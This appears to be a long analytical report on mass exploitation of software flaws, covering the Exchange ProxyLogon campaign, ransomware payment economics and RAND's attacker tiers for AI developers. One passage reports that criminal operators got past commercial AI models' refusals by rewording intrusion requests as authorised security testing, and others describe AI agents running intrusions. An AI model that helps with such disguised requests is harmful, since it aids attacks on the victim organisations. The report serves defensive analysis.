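The attacks stayed quiet through January and most of February. Microsoft attributed them to a group it calls Hafnium, which it judged to be state-sponsored and based in China. Hafnium's usual targets include infectious disease researchers, law firms, universities, defence contractors and think tanks. It installed web shells on Exchange servers, exported mailboxes and downloaded address books. Dubex, a Danish security firm, saw clients attacked on 18 January and warned Microsoft on 27 January. Volexity did so on 2 February. By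 18 February, Microsoft was planning to release patches on 9 March, its regular monthly date.

The attackers stopped being selective a few days before Microsoft released the patch. On 26 and 27 February, according to KrebsOnSecurity, they began scanning the whole internet for Exchange servers and rapidly installing web shells on them. Other espionage groups joined in before the patch was available, so they could not have learned of the flaws from it. ESET saw a group called Tick break into an East Asian IT company on 28 February. LuckyMouse and Calypso broke into government mail servers on 1 March, and the Winnti Group broke into an oil company's on 2 March, a few hours before the patch came out.

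Investigators suspected a leak. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies details of flaws in advance so they can prepare their products, and experts wondered whether one of those companies had passed the details on, according to The Hacker News (2021). The timing is consistent with a leak, since Microsoft told DEVCORE on 27 February that the patches were almost ready. Unit 42 also found that someone had protected a web shell on 28 February with the password "orange", possibly a reference to the researcher Orange Tsai. Only a small group should have known by then that Tsai was connected with Exchange, so the password suggests a leak, but the evidence is weak because "orange" is also an ordinary word.

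Microsoft released the patches on 2 March, a week earlier than planned and 58 days after the first known attack. Its announcement described "limited and targeted attacks", which was already out of date. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by the next day attackers had compromised tens of thousands of servers and were breaking into thousands more every hour. One unidentified group began at 04:23 UTC on 3 March, within hours of the patch, and ESET saw it target around 650 servers in three days. By 10 March ESET had identified more than ten groups that had probably used the flaws. Of those it could characterise, all but the mining gang were interested in espionage.

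Also on 10 March, someone published a working exploit on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. Microsoft took the exploit down, but other copies and automated attack scripts were soon circulating. The security firm F-Secure warned that even unskilled attackers could now take control of a vulnerable server.

### How many servers were open, and how many attackers entered

According to Microsoft, organisations ran 400,000 Exchange servers themselves. The Record's *Microsoft*, a news report on the patching effort, gives the company's later counts of servers still open to attack. The table combines these counts with figures from other sources.

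| Date in March 2021 | Servers still open | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | More than 125,000 | Unit 42 |
| 9 March | 100,000 | Microsoft, via KrebsOnSecurity |
| 10 March | 92,072 | RiskIQ, via The Hacker News |
| 12 March | 82,000 | Microsoft, via KrebsOnSecurity |
| Mid-March | 69,500 | Microsoft, via The Record |
| About three weeks after the patch | About 30,000 | Microsoft, via The Record |
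| About three weeks after the patch | 29,966 | RiskIQ, via The Hacker News |

The figures are consistent, although the last two are so close that they may come from the same scans. By Microsoft's figures, owners had protected three quarters of all servers within a week and more than 92% within about three weeks. Many still acted too late, because attackers could have installed a web shell before the patch.

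Estimates of how many servers attackers broke into vary much more. By 10 March, ESET had found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, but it could only detect them on machines that ran its products. Shadowserver (2021) scanned the internet and found web shells at 34,647 addresses. The scan would have missed any web shell that the server's owner had already deleted or that the attacker had put somewhere unusual.

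The largest estimate came from KrebsOnSecurity, which reported on 5 March that attackers had installed backdoors at at least 30,000 organisations in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, later explained that such totals come from large internet and hosting companies pooling what they see on their networks. The American figure is plausible, but the worldwide one is hard to believe because attackers would have had to breach about half of the Exchange servers Microsoft counted.

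In a statement that the Justice Department published in July 2025, an FBI official said that Hafnium had targeted over 60,000 US entities and successfully attacked more than 12,700. The second number is lower than Krebs's US figure, but the two don't contradict each other, since Krebs was counting the victims of every group. The FBI's number is an investigator's claim that no court has tested.

Many victims had several intruders at once. Shadowserver's scan found about seven web shells per affected address. One attacker can leave several shells, but ESET also saw multiple groups targeting the same organisation. Adding up each group's victims would therefore greatly overstate the number of organisations affected.

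### What the criminals did with the access

Criminals first used the flaws to install cryptocurrency miners, programs that use a computer's processing power to earn money for whoever installed them. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know who the victim is or negotiate with anyone. ESET saw a miner called DLTMiner arriving on Exchange servers from 02:53 UTC on 5 March. According to Microsoft, several mining campaigns that had previously attacked SharePoint, its document-sharing product, added Exchange to their targets in the first few days.

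The operators of Lemon Duck, another mining network, were more ambitious. They used stolen mailboxes to email their malware and installed password-stealing programs alongside the miner. On one server they found another attacker's web shell, removed it with a legitimate clean-up script and closed the flaw they had used to get in. If the server's owner had checked for the flaw, they might have found it closed and wrongly concluded that the server was safe.

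The first ransomware was DearCry. Microsoft, which calls it DoejoCrypt, says it began encrypting files in limited numbers shortly after the patch was released. The attackers installed a web shell and ran a script that copied the passwords stored on the server. They ran this script on many more servers than they encrypted, so they also had passwords from organisations that never received a ransom note. They sometimes encrypted a server less than half an hour after running the script.

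Black Kingdom appeared later and was cruder. It is evidently the same ransomware that Microsoft calls Pydomer, since Microsoft and Ducklin's *BlackKingdom ransomware still exploiting insecure Exchange servers* both describe a ransom note with the same oddly capitalised file name. Its operators carried out most of their break-ins between 18 and 20 March and left web shells on around 1,500 systems. They demanded $10,000 in Bitcoin for each computer. Mark Loman, an engineering director at the security company Sophos, thought it had the hallmarks of a "motivated script-kiddie", someone who relies on tools that others have written.

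The attack often went wrong. Not all of the 1,500 systems reached the ransomware stage, and on some the attackers left a note threatening to publish stolen data without having encrypted anything. Microsoft thought this might have been deliberate extortion or a failed encryption attempt. The script meant to spread the ransomware through the rest of a network was unlikely to work unless the victim had configured its computers very insecurely.

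On 25 March, only three weeks after the patch, Microsoft wrote that the overall number of ransomware attacks was still "extremely small". It warned that attackers had not yet launched a second stage on many compromised servers. The intruders might have been keeping their access for later, and stolen passwords can still work long after the owner removes the web shell.

Black Kingdom's part in the delayed wave seems to have been modest. The Justice Department's *Yemeni Man Charged in Federal Indictment Alleging He Sent ‘Black Kingdom’ Malware* (2025) alleges that the group's operators sent their malware to approximately 1,500 systems between March 2021 and June 2023. Microsoft had already counted about that many servers with the group's web shells by 25 March 2021, though the two totals may not measure quite the same thing. They also cover only one group, so they don't show how often other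 criminals used the passwords stolen that month.

### How the flaws reached criminals

A flaw that a state has been using can reach criminals in at least three ways. They can work out the flaw from the patch, copy a published exploit, or take over an earlier attacker's web shell.

The first method is patch-diffing, in which someone compares the software before and after the patch and infers the flaw from what changed. Vendors can't really prevent this, because customers need the corrected code and criminals can download it too. The Record's *Attacks on Exchange servers expand from nation-states to cryptominers* (2021) argued that this probably happened with Exchange, since criminals had joined the attacks in less than a week, before anyone had published an exploit or a detailed description of the flaws.

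If the code posted on GitHub on 10 March was the first to be published, the earliest criminal attacks came too soon to have used published code, but those attackers could still have used web shells that others had left on the servers. ESET noticed that the DLTMiner gang was installing its software on servers that others had already attacked, and could find no pattern in the web shells there. It thought the gang might be hijacking them. According to The Record, however, the security firm Red Canary described a group that used the Exchange flaws to install its own web shells before adding DLTMiner. The two accounts could both be right if they describe different servers.

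Black Kingdom most likely used published exploit code. The group started eight days after the exploit appeared on GitHub, and its own software was so poor that its members seem unlikely to have reconstructed a four-part exploit from a patch. But nobody has shown which exploit they used, and they had some experience, having previously broken into organisations through known flaws in Pulse Secure, a remote-access product. It is less clear how DearCry's operators got access. They may have bought it, since Microsoft notes that ransomware groups often use access brokers.

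The evidence therefore suggests that the first wave of criminals worked from the patch, and may also have used hijacked web shells, while later arrivals used published code. The suspected leak from Microsoft's partner programme might explain how several espionage groups obtained the flaws before 2 March, but none of the known criminal attacks began that early.

"A state's exploit passed to criminals" is therefore a slightly misleading description. Criminals could have used patch-diffing and published code even if Hafnium had never existed. DEVCORE, a private consultancy, found the main flaw within about two months of starting work on Exchange, and Microsoft would have released a patch on 9 March in any case. Hafnium and the other spies brought that date forward by a week and drew a great deal of attention to the flaws. They also left web shells on thousands of servers, which were the only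 thing criminals inherited from them directly.

### The FBI's clean-up and the prosecutions

Owners removed thousands of web shells during March, but hundreds were still in place on American servers at the end of the month. In April, the Justice Department (2021) announced that a court had allowed the FBI to remove them without first asking the owners. The FBI sent each web shell a command that made the server delete it. It was controlling these servers through a backdoor that somebody else had installed, as criminals do when they hijack a web shell.

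The operation removed only the web shells of one early group, which the Justice Department later identified as Hafnium. These may have been unusually hard for owners to find because each had its own file name and location. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so a ransomware group that had broken into the same organisation as Hafnium could have kept its access. The FBI tried to tell the owners afterwards, by email or through their internet providers.

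Prosecutions took much longer. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, in Milan in July 2025 at the request of the United States. Xu appeared in court in Houston in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. Prosecutors allege that he worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock Network and took instructions from officers of the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security. They say that Hafnium searched the mailboxes of an international law firm for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "HongKong". Xu is presumed innocent, and a co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large.

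If the allegations are accurate, state and criminal hacking were already hard to separate within Hafnium. Prosecutors describe a network of Chinese contractors who break into as many vulnerable computers as they can, look for information to sell to the government, and sell what it doesn't want to others. Such contractors can profit from attacking indiscriminately, a motive that intelligence officers don't share. This might help explain why a state campaign spread so widely in late February.

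The Black Kingdom prosecution is less advanced. In May 2025 a grand jury charged Rami Khaled Ahmed, a Yemeni national whom US authorities believe to be in Yemen. The Justice Department's list of victims includes a medical billing company in California, a ski resort in Oregon, a clinic in Wisconsin and schools in Pennsylvania. They seem to have had little in common except that they had not patched their Exchange servers in time.

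### Inherited reach, and whether the pattern recurs

Cl0p's reach in the MOVEit campaign came from a zero-day that it prepared itself and used before anyone could install a patch. The criminals who attacked Exchange did none of the original research and still had tens of thousands of servers to choose from, but many of their potential victims had already patched. Black Kingdom's 1,500 systems were about 2% of the 69,500 servers that were still vulnerable in mid-March. Cl0p reached about a fifth of the MOVEit servers that were online, by the rough estimate given earlier.

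The later attackers also reached a different kind of victim. In January, Hafnium could break into a well-run organisation because no patch existed. By late March, Black Kingdom could reach mostly organisations that had ignored more than two weeks of urgent warnings. But a state intelligence service and an apparent amateur exploited the same flaws less than eleven weeks apart, so the flaws used in a break-in are weak evidence of who the intruder is.

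Criminals had been adopting known flaws for some time before ProxyLogon. The miners had been attacking SharePoint and Black Kingdom had used the Pulse Secure flaws, so ProxyLogon was an unusually good addition to the flaws these groups already exploited. EternalBlue is the clearest case of others using a state's own exploit, but its most famous users were North Korea and the GRU, so it mainly shows an exploit passing from one state to others.

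Recent Cl0p campaigns don't fit the pattern of criminals exploiting a flaw after a state has. In the Oracle attacks of 2025, and probably in the Windchill attacks of 2026, people using the Cl0p name seem to have had the zero-day themselves. There is no sign that a state used either flaw first.

The time between a patch and the first attack varied widely across these cases. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and the first known criminal attacks on Exchange came less than three days after its patch. The MOVEit thefts began four days before the patch, and the Oracle break-ins began 56 days before. These few famous campaigns are too small and selective a sample to establish an average or a trend, since they leave out the flaws that criminals never exploited. Prompt patching would have stopped WannaCry, but keeping out the first Exchange miners would have required patching within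 about two days. Patching could not have prevented the first thefts from MOVEit or Oracle customers.

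## Why one exploit pays when it is used on everyone

A working exploit is expensive to obtain and very cheap to reuse. Cl0p spent up to two years preparing to attack MOVEit, but once its script worked, it could attack each additional server at almost no cost. With enough victims, such a group can profit even if nearly all of them refuse to pay.

### Scalable and non-scalable attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that the model security advice often starts with doesn't fit the internet as a whole. In that model, one determined attacker keeps trying until something works against one defender, who must therefore block every possible attack, which nobody has the resources to do. Close to two billion people were online by then, and many of them neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come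 to harm each year.

Herley's explanation was that attackers have to watch their costs. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it targets. Once a phisher has the infrastructure, for instance, sending ten million emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A non-scalable attack takes separate work for each victim, such as studying a company long enough to write an email its finance director will believe.

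Scalable attacks reach vastly more people than manual ones, so an attacker who works by hand has to pick victims worth far more than average. That is possible only if a few people hold most of the value, as with wealth or fame, and the attacker can identify them in advance. Attacking anyone else by hand isn't worth the time. This helps explain why many careless people escape harm, since most of them never experience most kinds of attack.

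Mass exploitation also hits organizations that attackers would not bother to target individually. A small pension fund would hardly justify months of work by a skilled intruder, but Cl0p could copy the fund's files from a payroll company's server with no extra effort. Extortion still takes more work as the number of victims grows, because someone has to sort the stolen files, contact the victims and negotiate with them.

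### The break-even point

Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, has a simple way of estimating what attackers earn. In Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), it multiplies the chance that each victim pays by the amount they would pay, and adds up the results. Subtracting the attackers' costs gives a formula for profit:

profit = N(pr − c) − F

The group breaks even when N = F / (pr − c), where N is the number of victims, F is the cost of the exploit, p is the share of victims that pay, r is the average payment, and c is the cost of handling one victim.

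Suppose that the exploit costs $1 million, 2% of victims pay, the average payment is $500,000 and handling each victim costs $1,000. Each victim brings in $10,000 on average, or $9,000 after handling costs, so the group needs 112 victims to break even. These numbers are invented but plausible. Coveware used a price of $500,000 for a zero-day in its example. The average payment among its clients in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.03 million and the median was $400,000, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

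A group with 112 victims would expect two or three of them to pay and would need three to make money. If victims decide independently, it would lose money about six times in ten. With 500 victims, it would expect ten to pay, and its chance of a loss would be well under 1%. Reaching more victims therefore lowers the criminals' risk of losing money as well as raising their expected profit.

A group whose handling cost c exceeds pr loses money on every victim, so reaching more victims won't help. Coveware describes criminals who scan for poorly protected network storage devices and encrypt them automatically. They typically set a low fixed price and refuse to negotiate, since negotiators cost money. At the other extreme, a group that bought a $500,000 zero-day and then spent four weeks working through a single network by hand would have to demand a very large ransom to recover its costs.

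### What Cl0p earned

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of the more than 100 victims of Cl0p's Accellion attacks paid, and that Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars. The exploit had reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If those figures are right, the exploit cost at most a few per cent of what Cl0p earned from it.

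The table gives Coveware's estimates for each campaign, except that the Oracle victim count is Google's. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2020–21 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000, including indirect victims | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
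| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None in Coveware's cases | Unknown |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Dozens | Among the lowest of any Cl0p campaign | Unknown |

MOVEit victims were about a tenth as likely to pay as Accellion victims, but there were so many of them that more may have paid in total.

In July 2023, within two months of the thefts, Coveware forecast that Cl0p might earn $75 million to $100 million from MOVEit, from "just a small handful of victims". The group had raised its demands sharply, and those who paid gave several times the average ransom of $740,144. The forecast is hard to reconcile with the later payment rate of 2.5%. If 50 to 75 organisations paid, they would have had to pay an average of $1 million to $2 million each to reach that total. If the 2.5% applies only to the 430 or so direct victims, about 11 paid, at an average of $7 million to $9 million each. The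 second reading fits the "small handful" better but requires very large individual payments.

The campaign would have been worthwhile even if Coveware's forecast was ten times too high. Cl0p would still have earned $7.5 million to $10 million, enough to pay for an exploit costing several million.

### Whether falling payment rates undermine the model

Victims have become much less willing to pay. Among Coveware's clients, 34% paid after an attack of any kind in the second quarter of 2023. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that the share was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, and James Finlay of Coveware told ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026) that it was 19% in the second quarter of 2026. When attackers had only stolen data, 15% paid, a record low according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than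 commonly advised* (2026). Rates rose slightly in the following quarter.

The main reason seems to be that victims have learned how little paying gets them. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept stolen data it had promised to delete. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* describes how MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid attackers to delete its data, and the attackers then began listing its clients on their leak site. Paying also doesn't remove a company's legal duty to report the breach.

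The Oracle campaign is the best evidence that victims have learned this lesson. Coveware had other explanations for why few victims paid in the two campaigns before it. Many MOVEit victims could work out what the thieves had taken, and the files stolen from Cleo's customers were not very sensitive. Oracle's customers had sensitive data and generally couldn't tell what had been taken. Many victims in that position would have paid in 2021, but few of Oracle's customers even replied to the attackers.

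Coveware's figures may overstate how far payment rates have fallen for mass campaigns. It counts only cases it handled, and its clients have hired advisers who tell them that paying achieves little. It also doesn't say how many Cleo victims it advised. If it advised 30 and none paid, the true payment rate could still be as high as about 10%.

A campaign with many victims can also succeed at a low payment rate. With the costs and payments in the example, a campaign with 430 victims needs only about 0.7% of them to pay, while one with 48 victims would need more than 4%. Falling payment rates therefore hurt small campaigns first and push attackers towards widely used products.

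Attackers can also ask for more. Finlay warned that the total going to criminals might not be falling, because the average payment had risen so much. Multiplying the payment rate by the average payment in Coveware's data gives about $250,000 per victim in the second quarter of 2023, only about $120,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and about $360,000 in the second quarter of 2026. A few enormous payments cause most of these swings, including some from law firms that a group called Silent Ransom had singled out, so we can infer little from them about what a mass campaign would earn.

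Cl0p evidently still thinks mass exploitation is worthwhile. It claimed 48 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, up from one in the second, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and SecurityWeek linked more than 40 of its named victims to the Windchill campaign. These attacks are limited evidence of profit, because a group that already has an exploit will use it whenever it expects the payments to exceed the handling costs, even if it will never recover what the exploit cost. Whether Cl0p keeps acquiring new exploits will be a better test of whether mass exploitation is profitable.

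Coveware expects some groups to return to encryption, which gives victims a stronger reason to pay than data theft alone. Akira, a ransomware group, already uses encryption against many victims. According to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), Akira used one vulnerability to attack a record number of mid-sized companies in July and August 2025, and victims paid its relatively small ransoms more often than average. Encryption usually requires spreading through a victim's network, so lower payment rates for stolen data could lead criminals to go deeper into networks.

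### Why spies save a zero-day and extortionists spend it

A zero-day loses much of its value when defenders learn about it, and every use gives them another chance to notice. If each break-in has a 1% chance of revealing the exploit, an attacker who uses it on ten organisations has about a 90% chance of keeping it secret, compared with less than 1% for an attacker who uses it on 500.

A spy usually wants to read a few organisations' mail for months or years. Extra victims add risk and bring little of interest, so it makes sense to use the exploit rarely. An extortionist only needs to copy the files, and then has to tell the victims about the theft to get paid. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, gave this as the reason criminals use zero-days quickly. After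 the first ransom note, investigators look for the way in, and the vendor soon has a patch. The group may then be unable to reach any server it hasn't already robbed.

A criminal who can stay hidden may take his time breaking into systems, since his deadline is the first ransom note. The attackers in the Oracle campaign were active for about seven weeks before they sent their ransom emails. A criminal can also wait before using an exploit, as Cl0p apparently did for 22 months with MOVEit.

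An attacker who waits to use a flaw risks rediscovery, which is when someone else finds the same flaw. This may have happened with ProxyLogon, which attackers were using within weeks of DEVCORE finding it, though a leak could explain some of that. If a flaw has a 10% chance each year of becoming known, an attacker who holds it for 22 months has about an 82% chance of still being able to use it. At 50% a year, the chance is 28%. Nobody knows the true rate for the MOVEit flaw, so it is hard to tell how lucky Cl0p was.

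Spies also have reason to attack everyone when they expect to lose an exploit soon. That would explain why Hafnium stopped being selective a few days before Microsoft's Exchange patch. Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese espionage groups seem to be sharing exploits more, and that more groups are using flaws around the time they are disclosed. So rapid mass exploitation, though typical of extortion, does not prove that extortion is the motive.

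### Why so many victims lose data at once

The software market largely determines how many organisations one exploit can reach. An exploit for a popular product can reach many at once, so their losses tend to happen together.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of being broken into in a given year. If the risks are independent, attackers will break into about ten of the companies in a typical year, and almost never into more than 30. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same product and the only danger is a flaw in it. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year attackers break into all of them. The average is still ten a year, but an insurer that could easily cover ten claims a year may not survive 1,000 at once. The victims would also compete for the same investigators in the same week.

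Real campaigns fall between these extremes, because some customers patch in time or keep the product off the public internet. Vendors add another source of correlation, since a company that sends its payroll and pension data to different contractors can still lose both if the contractors use the same file transfer product. Coveware notes that attackers now often take the same customer data more than once in a year through different software suppliers. In June 2026, attackers took millions of sales records belonging to customers of Klue, one of those suppliers.

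Victims' decisions to pay are correlated too. Victims often take advice from the same few law firms and negotiators, and their stolen files come from the same kind of system. If the files contain little of interest, as in the Cleo campaign, nearly all the victims may refuse to pay. Having many victims therefore protects an extortion group less than the calculation for 500 independent victims suggests.

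### How many zero-days criminals use

Google's yearly counts don't show a steady rise in criminal use of zero-days. Google tracked 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues tied about 10%, 6% and 10% of them to financially motivated groups. After the Oracle campaign, Hultquist said in a statement reposted by OpenText that large zero-day campaigns were becoming "a regular feature of cybercrime". The counts support at least the word "regular", since they include several criminal cases every year.

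Google could not attribute 48 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. The criminal share was 10% if criminals exploited none of those 48 and 63% if they exploited all of them, though neither extreme is likely. Attributing the others also involved some judgement. The count for spyware vendors is 15, but The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* gives 18 because it includes likely cases.

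A count of flaws is also a poor measure of the damage criminals do. A zero-day that a spyware customer uses on one journalist's phone counts the same as the MOVEit flaw. Breaking into a modern phone can require chaining three or more flaws, which further raises the spyware vendors' total. Criminals can succeed with fewer. Google found that flaws like the one in MOVEit were common in web-facing business products in 2025 and gave attackers a rudimentary way in. Exploits for such products should generally be cheaper to develop than those for phones, and each break-in can yield a whole company's files.

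### What AI changes in the calculation

AI could reduce the cost of the exploit, F, by helping criminals find flaws and write code to exploit them. In the earlier example, cutting F from $1 million to $100,000 lowers the break-even point from 112 victims to 12. Products with only a few dozen customers would then be worth attacking.

A lower handling cost, c, makes less difference in that example. Reducing it from $1,000 to $100 lowers the break-even point only to 102 victims. It matters much more when few victims pay. If the payment rate fell to 0.2%, each victim would bring in $1,000 on average, only enough to cover the handling cost, and the group could never recover the price of its exploit. With a handling cost of $100, it could break even at 1,112 victims. By lowering handling costs, AI could keep mass extortion profitable at payment rates where it would otherwise lose money.

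Cheaper labour would also weaken Herley's distinction. Moving through a company's network by hand is non-scalable work, and a criminal group has only so many skilled people to do it. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a series of steps towards a goal. If they could do most of that work, a group could move deep into many networks at once.

In May 2026, Google reported the first known criminal zero-day exploit that was probably built with AI. According to Help Net Security, it targeted a popular open-source system administration tool and let attackers get past the second login step. The exploit script contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. Those clues are better evidence that a model wrote the script than that it found the flaw, but Google also had evidence that a model found the flaw, according to CityNews'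 *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026). Google hasn't named the group, the tool or the AI model.

The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google helped the vendor deal with the flaw first. Google said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The exploit was less powerful than the ones for MOVEit and Exchange, because it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. The group would have needed stolen credentials for each organisation it wanted to break into. The case is good evidence that criminals can use AI to help develop a zero-day, but it doesn't show how much money or time the AI saved them.

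*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers Google's next report of this kind, about a financially motivated group that used several AI agents working together to steal the credentials. Hultquist called this a mass exploitation campaign and expected criminals to favour attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to. One breached company can yield hundreds of credentials, so the group may have breached far fewer organisations than the total suggests, and a stolen password is worth little until somebody uses or sells it. Still, the campaign was much faster than Cl0p's mass theft from MOVEit users, which took four days, and a six-hour campaign could finish before most security teams had met to discuss it.

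The most detailed evidence about the work of handling each victim comes from a server that criminals left exposed. The security company SOCRadar found records there of 8,257 messages in 133 sessions with AI models, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). The operators worked with the ransomware groups INC and The Gentlemen and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. For each victim, a person wrote instructions and approved every step, and an AI agent carried out the intrusion. The agents used commercial models, and when a model refused a request, the operators reworded it to look like authorised security testing.

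These criminals used AI to go deep into company networks, taking control of Windows computers where they could and looking for financial, legal and personnel files. They relied heavily on known weaknesses. The flaws they exploited were publicly catalogued, and at one victim a single reused password gave access to the servers, backups and security systems. According to their own notes, they had mixed results against the security software that large companies use. The AI agents appear to have saved labour, but a person still had to review each step, which limits how many victims one operator can handle.

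Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers believe a campaign called JadePuffer, which they identified in July 2026, was the first ransomware attack driven entirely by AI. It also suggests that AI might explain the record number of ransomware attacks that quarter. A simpler possible explanation is that more gangs were active. Help Net Security reports that 117 groups claimed at least one victim in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second. Criminals make these claims themselves, and victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks in the count Infosecurity Magazine used.

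### AI-assisted patching

Defenders can use the same tools. Charrier and colleagues expect AI agents to help vendors find and fix unknown flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic has started Project Glasswing, in which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies are trying to secure important software against models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI has released a version of ChatGPT for defenders of critical infrastructure.

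If this works, the easiest flaws will disappear and new exploits will cost more. Holding on to an exploit will also become riskier, because an attacker who found a flaw with AI has to expect that a defender with a similar model will find it too. A 22-month wait like Cl0p's would be much less likely to succeed. Attackers might therefore use exploits sooner and on more victims, which could make spies behave more like extortionists.

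It is not clear which side will gain more, or how soon. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, expects AI to make organisations safer from routine attacks in the long run, according to an Associated Press report republished by CityNews. But he expects a dangerous transition first, because there is so much existing code to fix and the work could take years.

Customers who run the software themselves must also install a fix before it protects them. Each patch gives criminals a clue to the flaw it corrects, as the first Exchange patches probably did, and AI could help them work out the flaw faster. When a vendor releases more patches, customers who install them quickly are better protected, but those who take weeks will have more known flaws unpatched at any one time.

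## Where untargeted campaigns fall in the attacker tiers used for AI

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts untargeted attacks in the lowest two of its five attacker categories and the work of well-known criminal groups in the third. Cl0p's MOVEit campaign fits both descriptions, because it was an untargeted attack by a well-known criminal group. The choice of category matters to AI developers because RAND matches each one with a level of protection, and the third level is the lowest at which it tells defenders to assume that attackers have zero-days.

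### RAND's five categories of attack

RAND wanted developers and policymakers to share a vocabulary for the attackers a security plan should stop. It interviewed 32 experts for the study, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. The resulting categories, OC1 to OC5, grade operations rather than groups, so the same gang can run an OC3 operation against a bank it has chosen and an OC2 operation against anyone with an old mail server.

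| Category | People | Time | Budget | What outside attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
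| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades |

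The budget figures are rough upper limits. An operation that costs $50,000 is too expensive for OC2 and so belongs in OC3, although it uses only a twentieth of the OC3 budget. OC3 also includes insiders, such as senior researchers, who have much less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped insiders with syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment.

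Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access, which RAND deliberately reduces to one scale. It calls the categories monotonic, meaning that each one includes the capacities of all those below it. If untargeted campaigns belong in OC2, a developer that can withstand OC3 or OC4 operations should withstand these campaigns too. Anyone who thinks that they threaten developers at every tier has to show either that they belong in a higher category or that the defences for the higher categories don't stop them.

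RAND (2024) defines its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by categories of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts. At SL2 it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, which RAND describes as "moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks". SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is for most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

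These definitions use words like "likely" and "most", so even a developer that has fully reached a level should expect some attacks from the matching category to succeed. RAND also lists the security measures it would expect at each level, as benchmarks for a security team to adapt rather than a pass-or-fail standard.

### Why RAND ranks untargeted attacks so low

RAND places untargeted or lower-priority operations in lower tiers than the attackers' skills alone would suggest. OC1 includes experienced hackers who carry out "completely untargeted 'spray and pray' attacks", trying the same thing on everyone in the hope that it works on someone. OC2 includes "capable hacker groups when executing untargeted or lower-priority attacks".

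This is probably because attackers who don't care whom they hit usually put little effort into each victim. They send phishing emails in bulk, guess common passwords or scan for flaws with published exploits. RAND notes that ready-made toolkits allow people with extremely limited expertise to test systems for a wide range of known flaws. Good basic security should stop most of these attacks.

Black Kingdom's crude attacks on unpatched Exchange servers fit this description well. Its skill, spending and choice of victims each suggest OC1 or OC2.

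The MOVEit campaign doesn't fit nearly as well, because Cl0p put little effort into each victim but a great deal into the exploit, the web shell and the automation, and it used them against every victim.

RAND's appendix on attack methods distinguishes flaws that an attacker looks for in one target's systems from flaws in widely used software, and gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of attacks that used the second kind. RAND expects large organisations, such as states, to invest heavily in finding flaws of the second kind and to use them in many operations. Once an attacker has found such a flaw, RAND writes, the marginal cost of exploiting it "might be very low". Mass exploitation relies on essentially the same economics, but RAND's category descriptions treat an untargeted attack as a modest one.

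### What the feasibility scores measure

RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer and scored each from 1 to 5 for every category of operation. The table shows the four that involve software flaws. It also shows attacks through vendors, which is how most MOVEit victims lost data.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
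| Exploiting reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
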